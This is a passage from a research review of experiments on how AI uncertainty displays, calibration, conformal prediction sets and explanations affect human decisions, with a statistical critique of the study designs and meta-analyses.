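Four of the five researchers behind the Census and COMPAS experiment later tested this idea in two online experiments. They reported the results in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), which was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Each participant judged 40 profiles in the same format as before. The profiles came from Census, a German dataset on credit risk and a dataset on whether students passed a course. The AI, a random forest,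 was right on 88% of the selected Census profiles, 76% of the credit profiles and 82% of the student profiles.

The first experiment randomly assigned 445 people to work unaided, see a prediction, or see a prediction with a graphic of the model's uncertainty. Predictions raised accuracy a lot, and the uncertainty display raised it slightly further (p = 0.049).

The published test statistics imply that the display raised scores by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the gain from the prediction itself. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people, as they did in the 2021 experiment, the display added nearly 3 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.23 standard deviations, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to half a standard deviation. The paper's main text does not report whether the gain differed between datasets.

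People who saw the AI's uncertainty also had the closest match between confidence and accuracy, followed by those who saw only its prediction. By contrast, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations from a language model made people more confident but no more accurate (accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after).

Neither experiment by Marusich and colleagues had an explanation condition, so neither shows that uncertainty helps more than explanations do. Comparing them with the 2021 experiment does not show this either. The gain from anchors on Census was about as large as the gain from uncertainty, and it may have missed statistical significance only because the groups were a third of the size.

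The second experiment compared ways of displaying the uncertainty. All 600 participants saw a prediction with either a single probability or a range of probabilities, shown on a dial with a needle or as a plot of dots. Neither choice detectably affected accuracy (p = 0.60 and p = 0.69) or how well confidence matched accuracy. The team had predicted that ranges would work better than single probabilities, and that dots would show a range better than a needle.

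With 300 people on each side of these comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.16 standard deviations, so a large advantage for any of these designs is unlikely. But the second experiment had no AI-only group, so it could not repeat the main finding of the first.

### How the team calculated and checked the uncertainty

For each profile, the researchers made 100 copies with a little random noise added to the inputs. They ran the random forest on every copy and took the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities. A narrow range means small changes to the profile hardly affect the model's output.

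Marusich and colleagues then checked the probabilities against the true answers using a Brier score. Suppose the copies of a profile all give "yes" a probability of about 0.8. The score is 0.04 if the true answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". They found that a score of about 0.25 separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones very accurately, and took this as evidence that the uncertainty estimates were good.

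That test is too easy to pass. A model that picks whichever answer has a probability above 50% will score below 0.25 when it is right and above 0.25 when it is wrong, provided the copies give similar results. A model that always displayed 99% would pass even if it were right only 70% of the time. A more informative test would count how many of the predictions displayed at around 80% were right. The team made better use of the score when it compared two ways of estimating uncertainty and kept the one that scored better.

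A deployed system does not have the true answers for new cases, and Marusich and colleagues write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. A bank could check its model on past loans, but its probabilities might no longer be accurate if the economy or the mix of applicants changed.

### Confidence scores and explanations in one task

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task. Participants guessed whether people in the Census data earned more than $50,000. They gave a first answer, saw information from a gradient boosted model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. The study used equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. The model was right on about 75% of these cases, as a calibrated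 model would be, while people alone were right on 65%.

In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct about similar people. These participants switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The pattern was the same when people decided whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

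Yet the scores did not significantly improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was low, people's own answers were no better than its predictions, and when its confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already. However, the margin of error is nearly half a standard deviation, so the result is compatible with the gain that Marusich and colleagues found.

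In the second experiment, nine new participants saw each prediction with a bar chart of its SHAP values. They switched about equally often at every level of model confidence, just as people had with the prediction alone. The researchers had hoped that an unsure model would produce a visibly mixed chart and make people more cautious. Nearly equal totals on the two sides of the chart do show that the model is unsure, but participants would have had to add up the bars in their heads to notice.

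This comparison gives some evidence that people adjust their reliance more readily to a confidence score than to feature weights. It gives very little evidence about which leads to better decisions. Each of the three groups had nine people, so the study could have missed even a difference in accuracy of almost a full standard deviation. The researchers also recruited the explanation group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

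A better test would randomly assign people to see the AI's prediction alone, with its confidence, with an explanation, or with both. With about 150 people per group, the test would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gain as large as the one from showing uncertainty in Marusich and colleagues' first experiment.

### How an overconfident model misleads

Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of small-business loans correctly and a model judges 70% correctly. If the model displays a confidence of 70%, an officer who knows their own record will keep their own judgement. If it displays 90%, the officer will defer to it and make ten more mistakes per hundred loans. Underconfidence also leads to mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time but displays 70%, the officer will ignore it and make ten more mistakes per hundred loans than if they had deferred.

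Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overconfidence and underconfidence in a simulated AI both did harm when people matched photographs to three American cities. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group of 42 people, and only its displayed confidence differed.

| Average confidence shown | AI's advice adopted | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy |
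|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people in advance how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy, and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. They followed wrong advice less often than the first group but rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy rose by about the same amount (8.0 points). The warning had lowered their trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores.

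The matching AI was calibrated only on average. A model that displayed 70% for every photograph and was right 70% of the time would meet the same standard, but its scores would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used the actual errors of trained neural networks. In one experiment, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve loans. A standard correction reduced the average gap between the network's stated confidence and its accuracy from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. The correction hardly changed people's trust or how closely their ratings followed the predictions.

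A second correction, based on prospect theory, did make people's ratings follow the predictions more closely. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. With the setting Nizri and colleagues used, people would treat a displayed 90% as about 79%, so their correction displays a number closer to 90% when the real chance is about 80%.

Calibration may still matter for decisions despite these findings. The main measure was the correlation between each person's ratings and the predictions. This correlation stays the same if someone becomes more willing to cancel by the same amount on every day, so it would miss much of the general increase in reliance that Li and colleagues found. A higher correlation also does not show that people made better decisions.

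### Learning from the AI's confidence

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could use only the AI's displayed confidence to decide. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

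The paper models how people interpret the displayed confidence *c* with the formula

log( *v* / (1 − *v*) ) = *b* + *w* × log( *c* / (1 − *c*) )

where *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is general trust, and *w* is sensitivity to changes in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the number at face value. The estimated starting averages were 0.60 and 0.69, so a new participant would treat a display of 70% as a 77% chance of being right. In the overconfident group, an AI displaying 70% was in fact right only about a quarter of the time (calculated from the published settings).

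People in this group judged 55% of the first ten trials correctly and 87% of the last ten. By the end, they did as well as people with a normally confident AI. Learning was harder when higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. In that case, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern well.

A loan officer would find even ordinary overconfidence much harder to correct, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) identifies another condition that affects learning. It proves that people can learn more efficiently how best to use an AI if its confidence is perfectly aligned with their confidence in their own predictions.

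People may also learn poorly from a well-calibrated display. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with a neural network that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted class.

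Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. At the start, participants were right on about 70% of cells, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has to give extreme probabilities for most cells, so a novice who copied its level of certainty would still be overconfident.

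When the researchers converted the probabilities to "yes" or "no", all three groups showed accuracy gains of about 3 to 4 points, with no detectable difference between them. An experiment that asked only for a choice would therefore have missed the benefit of the cautious display. But people took the test alone, so the result does not show which display would help them most while they are using the AI.

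### Lists of possible answers

A model can also show uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many to include so that the list, called a prediction set, contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

The method uses cases with known answers. In the basic version, each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so higher scores mean worse predictions. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability above 0.15. If the model gives "bottle" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, the set contains only "bottle". If the probabilities are 0.4 for "bottle", 0.3 for "vase" and 0.2 for "jar", the set contains all three.

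The guarantee is that

P( the right answer is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the chosen error rate, here 10%. It holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones. But it is an average over all cases, and the sets may miss the right answer more often for some groups of cases.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks. Within each task, people worked unaided, saw the model's top three answers, or saw a conformal set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

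| Task | Possible answers | Average size of conformal set | Gain over top three, in standard deviations | Model's first choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 1.68 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 2.49 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 10 | 1.82 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

People were significantly more accurate on every task when shown conformal sets than when shown the model's top three answers. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length showed how sure the model was. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. When Cresswell and colleagues used a version that produced longer sets for the same task, accuracy was 56.9%.

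The trial had no group that saw a single answer with its probability, so it cannot show that sets work better than a confidence score. On emotions and names, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the model's first choice, which was not marked in sets with more than one answer. Sets are also less useful on a yes-or-no task such as Census, where a set with both answers shows only that the model is unsure.

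*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that an ideal decision-maker can use a calibrated probability to choose the best action, but that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. For example, a set containing "benign" and "malignant" looks the same whether the chance of cancer is 15% or 60%, though a doctor might treat those patients differently.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, the expert first proposes a set of possible answers. The AI then removes unlikely answers and adds ones the expert may have missed. The method's guarantees apply to the set's contents, and the expert still has to choose an answer from it.

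## How participants, tasks and experimental design change the result

The effect of an explanation on people's decisions can change even when the technique, the dataset and the response format stay the same. Researchers also choose who takes part, what participants do with an explanation, whether they learn the right answers and how to score their decisions. A few teams have changed some of these choices while keeping the same explanations and much the same material, and reached different conclusions.

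### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

In a 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and the same two kinds of explanation whether people were predicting the AI's answer or making the decision themselves. Both tasks were a choice between two options.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
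| Explanation that people trusted more | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Explanation that worked better when the AI erred | Neither (40% and 41% correct) | Similar plates |

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains why the two tasks gave different results. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. People found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding in the prediction task, so they may have been more likely to skip checking them when they had the choice.

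The two experiments recruited people separately and paid them differently, and only participants in the prediction task saw the true fat content. The comparison between them is therefore not randomised. But the team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The team also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use explanations, changes how they use them. But these participants may also have differed from online workers in other ways.

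### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people doing their own job. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for a random forest to classify. They first saw only the payment details, then also the model's risk score, and finally also the six features that most influenced the score. The features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method.

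In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought back the same analysts and used the same three explanation methods, but changed much of the design.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50%, by selection | 15%, the actual rate |
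| Possible answers | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Measure of a good decision | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Payments per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Meaningless explanations for comparison | None | Random features, and irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a timestamp |

Both teams also measured speed. The next table gives accuracy in both experiments, and lost revenue and decision time in the second.

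| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, second | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
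| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than random ones. Analysts were nonetheless more confident in their decisions with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

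Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can change a study's findings. They describe the gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not. By a rough calculation from the published figures, explanations had an average effect of 7 points (margin of error 8) in the first experiment and about zero (margin of error 4) in the second. That difference could be due to chance. The score itself had an effect of minus 11 points in the first experiment and plus 6 in the second, a difference that chance would not easily produce. The two experiments are therefore better evidence that design changes the value of a prediction than that it changes the value of an explanation.

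Changing only the share of fraudulent payments can reverse a ranking of conditions by accuracy. In the first experiment, analysts with only the payment details caught 36% of the fraud and wrongly declined 16% of honest payments. With LIME, they caught 27% and wrongly declined 10%. At these rates, on a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone and about 80% with LIME. The details-only condition, which was the most accurate in the experiment, would have been less accurate than all three explanation conditions.

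Accuracy also doesn't measure what mistakes cost. After consulting the analysts, the second team estimated that a missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly declined payment cost 0.8 times its value. At those costs, an analyst should decline any payment with more than a 21% chance of fraud. In the second experiment, LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, though neither difference from the score alone was significant. Approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table.

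In both experiments, the analysts worked through the main stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparisons. The second experiment introduced SHAP explanations before the others and meaningless explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the time they saw the meaningless ones, which would make SHAP look slow by comparison.

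### Professionals and online workers

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that experiments with online workers cannot show how experts would use an explanation. An expert may know enough to spot a bad reason, but may also learn less from a good one. The team suggests that the fraud model in their study used the same signals as the analysts, which would leave the explanations little to add.

In interviews, the analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One ignored them when they did not make sense and so worked faster, while another read them carefully and double-checked them. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier payments, which a list of feature weights does not show.

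Neither fraud experiment included online workers, so neither can show that expertise made a difference. Comparing the analysts with the online workers in the Census and COMPAS experiment would not isolate the effect of expertise, because the task, the model and the explanations also differ. Pooled analyses that sort studies by type of participant have the same problem. To test directly whether expertise matters, researchers would give experts and novices the same cases, randomly show explanations to half of each group, and compare the effect of the explanations in the two groups.

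Such tests are rare partly because experts are scarce. Five hundred payments per condition show in fair detail how three analysts work, but give little information about other fraud analysts. The small number matters less for the retailer itself, because these three were all the analysts available for the work.

### Whether people read the explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared ways of presenting feature attributions and found that many participants hardly looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 online participants who judged whether Portuguese university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature weights as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

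In the second round of the study, the team hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Yet participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, and quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them, so they may have skipped explanations that were unlikely to change their minds.

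When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22. Text and bar charts were tested in a later round with a different AI, so the comparison with the no-explanation group was not randomised.

| Participants who saw text explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
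|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were more selective, but not clearly more than participants overall, who switched answers 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory.

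Participants who skip explanations dilute the measured effect of explanations, as do those who ignore the task. If only 13% read an explanation that raises their accuracy by 10 points, the group's average rises by 1.3 points. Making everyone read it would show the larger effect, but would also repeat the problem with the prediction task, where people study explanations they might otherwise ignore. The smaller number is more useful to a designer deciding whether to add an explanation to a real system, as long as the system's users have about as much reason to read it as the participants did.

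### Feedback and learning

People may have little reason to read explanations if they never find out which ones are worth their attention. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most experiments give people too little chance to learn. It reanalyses the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback in any condition.

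The team compared human-AI synergy with and without feedback, measured in standard deviations.

| Condition | Average synergy | 95% credible interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

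This is plausible, but none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. The 24 effect sizes come from at most ten studies, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the association kept its direction when the team adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time. Synergy, where people working with an AI outperform both the AI and people alone, also differs from the effect of explanations. People who saw both feedback and explanations might have achieved synergy because the feedback taught them when to defer to the AI, regardless of what the explanations contained.

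Feedback alone does not ensure that people benefit from explanations or advice. Participants in the Census and COMPAS experiment were told the right answer after every profile, and anchors still produced no clear benefit. In Green and Chen's experiment on risk estimates, the group with feedback was the only advised group that did not reliably improve.

How much people can learn depends on the task. If a person and a model disagree on a third of the profiles, even a careful tally of who was right over 50 profiles estimates the accuracy gap with a standard error of about 8 points. A model that is 20 points more accurate than the person, as on Census, would usually stand out, but one that is 5 points more accurate, as on COMPAS, would not. Berger and colleagues likewise warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

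Session averages can also hide learning that happens late in the session. Only three of the ten feedback studies examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The fraud analysts normally receive regular feedback on their decisions but had none between the stages of the second experiment, so they might have made better use of explanations after a few months at work.

### Telling participants what a good decision is

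Participants who receive no feedback depend on the instructions to learn how common each outcome is and how far to trust the model. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that the instructions often leave this out. In their view, researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal agent could have worked out the best decision from the same information. Participants therefore need to know how their decisions are scored, and enough about the data to judge how likely each outcome is.

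Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions examined, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

The paper's main example is an imaginary experiment in which 500 people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. All of them see each flight's details and a model's prediction and confidence, and half also see a LIME explanation. They know the model is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but they don't know how often flights are delayed. The group with explanations follows wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

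Participants need more than a model's overall accuracy to judge how far to trust a particular prediction. Suppose 20 of 100 flights are delayed, and the model predicts a delay for ten of those and for ten punctual flights. It is right about 80 of the 100 flights, but only half of its "delay" predictions are correct, compared with 87.5% of its "no delay" predictions. A participant who knows only the 80% figure will trust a "delay" prediction too much, because the instructions left out necessary information rather than because the participant is biased. The confidence score could supply this information, but only if participants know exactly what the percentage refers to.

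The result also depends on whether participants know how their decisions are scored. A flight with a 40% chance of delay is worth booking if the penalty is the same for booking a delayed flight as for passing up an on-time one, but not if the penalty for booking a delayed flight is high enough. Participants who do not know the scoring will guess, and their guesses may differ from one study to the next.

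This criticism does not undo random assignment. If people with explanations make worse decisions than people without them, the explanations did harm in that setting, whether or not anyone behaved irrationally. What the experiment cannot show is why, and so whether the harm would occur elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues separate four ways to lose points:

- starting with a wrong idea of how common each outcome is
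- failing to take in what is on the screen
- failing to revise one's beliefs correctly
- choosing the wrong action for what one believes.

Analysts used to a queue with 15% fraud would have suffered the first kind of loss when half the payments were fraudulent. Explaining the model's score would do little to correct that, but a sentence telling them the fraud rate might.

### Varying one thing at a time, in every combination

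The fraud experiments cannot show which change mattered because the second team made all the changes at once. A crossed design tests every combination of the factors under study. For example, researchers could cross explanations (shown or not) with feedback (given or not) and the share of positive cases (15% or 50%), which makes eight groups.

With 100 people in each of the eight conditions, the comparison between explanations and no explanations uses all 800. Researchers can use the same data to test whether the effect of explanations depends on feedback or on the share of positive cases. If the standard deviation of people's scores is about 10 points, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the effects with and without feedback. If only three experts are available, each could work under all eight conditions in a random order, though what they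 learn in one condition may affect their decisions in the next.

### Datasets as a sample

Crossing shows whether an effect differs between the datasets in an experiment. A claim about datasets in general also has to allow for the ones that nobody tested. If the true explanation effect varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation τ, and researchers test *J* datasets with equal numbers of people on each, the average effect has a standard error of

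√( τ² / *J* + sampling variance )

The second term comes from testing a limited number of people and shrinks as more take part. The first term shrinks only when researchers add datasets. With a τ of 3 points and two datasets, the first term alone gives a standard error of 3 / √2, or about 2.1 points, however many people take part.

The table assumes a τ of 3 points and scores that vary by 10 points between people, with half of the participants seeing explanations.

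| Number of datasets | 200 participants | 2,000 participants | Unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Testing 200 people across five datasets gives a more precise estimate for datasets in general than testing 2,000 people on two datasets. The Census and COMPAS experiment had 200 people in its AI-only and explanation conditions, so on these assumptions, its average explanation effect would estimate the effect on other datasets with a margin of error of about 5 points.

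Even that is optimistic, because it treats τ as known. With two datasets, researchers have only one difference from which to estimate τ. The usual 95% interval then extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 when τ is known. With a standard error of 2.1 points, that is 27 points in each direction, which is too wide to be useful. With ten datasets, the multiplier falls to about 2.3.

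The formula also assumes that the datasets are a random sample from a larger population, but researchers pick familiar ones, such as the versions of the Census data that recur in this literature. Adding another five popular benchmarks would help less than the table suggests if they resemble each other more than they resemble the records of a bank or a hospital. The same reasoning applies to cases and people. If thousands of people judge the same four loan applications, the experiment still has a sample of only four applications.

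### Mapping many designs at once

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2022) extend this idea from datasets to whole experiments. Social scientists usually test one theory in one setting and assume that the results will eventually be fitted together in the literature. The researchers argue that this process is inefficient at best and often does not happen. The Mack Institute's *Mapping the Murky Waters*, a plain account by one of the researchers, attributes the problem to experiments being set up too differently for anyone to compare their findings.

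The proposed alternative is an integrative experiment. Researchers first list the ways experiments on a question could differ, then run a sample of the possible combinations under a common procedure. They test each theory by how well it predicts the results of untried combinations.

Studies of AI explanations might vary across five techniques, 20 datasets, three response formats, three levels of AI accuracy, feedback or none, and experts or novices, which makes 3,600 combinations. Nobody could test them all properly, but a team could test 200 of them with 40 people each, half of whom see explanations. With a margin of error of about 6 points, each experiment would be far too imprecise by itself. Together, the 200 could show whether the effect of explanations grows with the AI's accuracy or disappears without feedback. If a model fitted to these results also predicted the results for the next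 50 combinations, that would be much better evidence of generality than another significant result on the Census dataset.

The method depends on researchers listing the relevant factors. If they leave out how long it takes to check an explanation, its influence will look like unexplained variation between datasets. A team that fixes the list and the procedure early may also miss better ways of studying the question. Some combinations of factors are hard to test because few hospitals could supply hundreds of radiologists. Recruiting 8,000 participants online is feasible, but most would be the kind of people Amarasinghe and colleagues consider poor stand-ins for experts.

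### Simulated users

Simulating participants is a cheaper way to explore many designs. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a model of how people use feature weights to predict an AI's output. They first listened to 20 students think aloud while predicting an AI's labels for wines and other cases with five inputs each. Some students added up the weights for and against each label. Others recalled cases with similar values on the most important inputs, or ignored the explanation.

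The model turns these strategies into calculations. When a simulated person relies on memory, each remembered case has a weight of

*e*^(−α*d*) / √*t*

where *d* is how different the remembered case is from the new one, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and α is how strongly differences count. A case seen four times as long ago therefore counts half as much. If the remembered "high quality" wines have a total weight of 0.8 and the "low quality" ones 0.4, the simulated person answers "high quality" with a probability of two thirds.

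The team then fitted the model to the answers of 335 online participants across three datasets. Some saw only how important each input was, while others also saw which label it favoured. In the first group, a strategy that ignored the explanations fitted best in 22% to 35% of the test sessions that included them. In the second, everyone who was not guessing seemed to add up the weights. The average scores of simulated and real participants were closely correlated (0.988), though the simulations used settings and strategies estimated from the real participants.

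Bin Rawshan and colleagues used the fitted model to run experiments that would be expensive with real people. On the wine data, simulated participants without explanations became less accurate as the number of inputs rose, while those with signed weights became more accurate. The team presents such results as hypotheses to test in human studies. The results rest on the assumption that people would use the same strategies with nine inputs as with five.

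The evidence for the model is also weaker than the correlation suggests. The model predicted individual answers better than three standard machine-learning models, but it has several adjustable settings. On a measure that penalises such settings, where lower is better, it did worse than a small neural network for people who saw signed weights (25.7 compared with 21.3). For people who saw no explanations, or importance alone, it was ahead by only about 1 point.

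The larger limitation is that every participant in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, real or simulated, was predicting the AI's answer. Someone can work out that answer by adding up SHAP values without knowing whether it is right. Buçinca and colleagues found the same limitation in their experiment with plates of food. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions would require an extended model that includes what people know about the subject, when they bother to read an explanation and what they do when they disagree with it.

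## What the pooled studies show

Few teams have the resources to test hundreds of designs, but researchers can statistically combine existing experiments in a meta-analysis. Four meta-analyses published between 2022 and October 2026 include results on AI explanations, and their findings appear to disagree. Two found no significant difference when AI systems gave explanations, one found a small gain, and the newest found that people gained more from AI systems that explained their output.

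### How to average studies that differ

Experiments measure performance in different units, so the first step is to convert each result into a standardised effect. All four meta-analyses use Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation of people's scores

*J* corrects for small samples and is slightly less than 1. On Census, explanations raised scores by 3 points, and scores varied by about 10.6 points between people, so *g* is 0.28.

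Two effects with the same *g* can differ in practical importance. In the data Schemmer and colleagues collected, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points in the experiment on plates of food, a *g* of 0.50. They raised it by 8 points in a small diabetes experiment, but *g* was 1.36 because people's scores were only about half as spread out. Asking each person more questions also reduces the spread, so a longer test can give a larger *g* for the same gain.

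A random-effects model assumes that true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of τ, just as they did from dataset to dataset in the earlier calculation. Each study gets the weight

1 / (τ² + *s*²)

where *s* is the study's standard error. A large study has a small *s*, but it still covers only one setting, so τ² limits its influence. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, a comparison with 312 people has a weight of 15.7% and one with 18 people has 4.6%.

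I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from differences in true effects. The usual formula for *k* results is

I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

*Q* adds up each result's squared distance from the average, divided by its sampling variance. If all the true effects were equal, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues had 11 comparisons and a *Q* of 23.24, which is 13.24 above the expected 10, so I² was 13.24 / 23.24, or 57%.

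I² depends on how precisely the studies measure their effects, so it does not show how much the true effects vary. If the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of only 0.1, I² is 10% when every study has a standard error of 0.3, and 96% when the studies are larger and every standard error is 0.02.

A prediction interval shows the variation directly. It gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time:

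average ± *t* × √( τ² + SE² )

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Schemmer and colleagues estimated an average explanation effect of 0.07, with a τ² of 0.0737 and an SE² of about 0.0132. For 11 comparisons, *t* is 2.262, so the interval is

0.07 ± 2.262 × √( 0.0737 + 0.0132 ) = −0.60 to 0.74

which matches the published −0.59 to 0.74 apart from rounding. The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from −0.15 to 0.30. More studies would narrow it further, but they would not make the settings more alike. With this τ, the prediction interval would still run from about −0.5 to 0.6 after a thousand studies.

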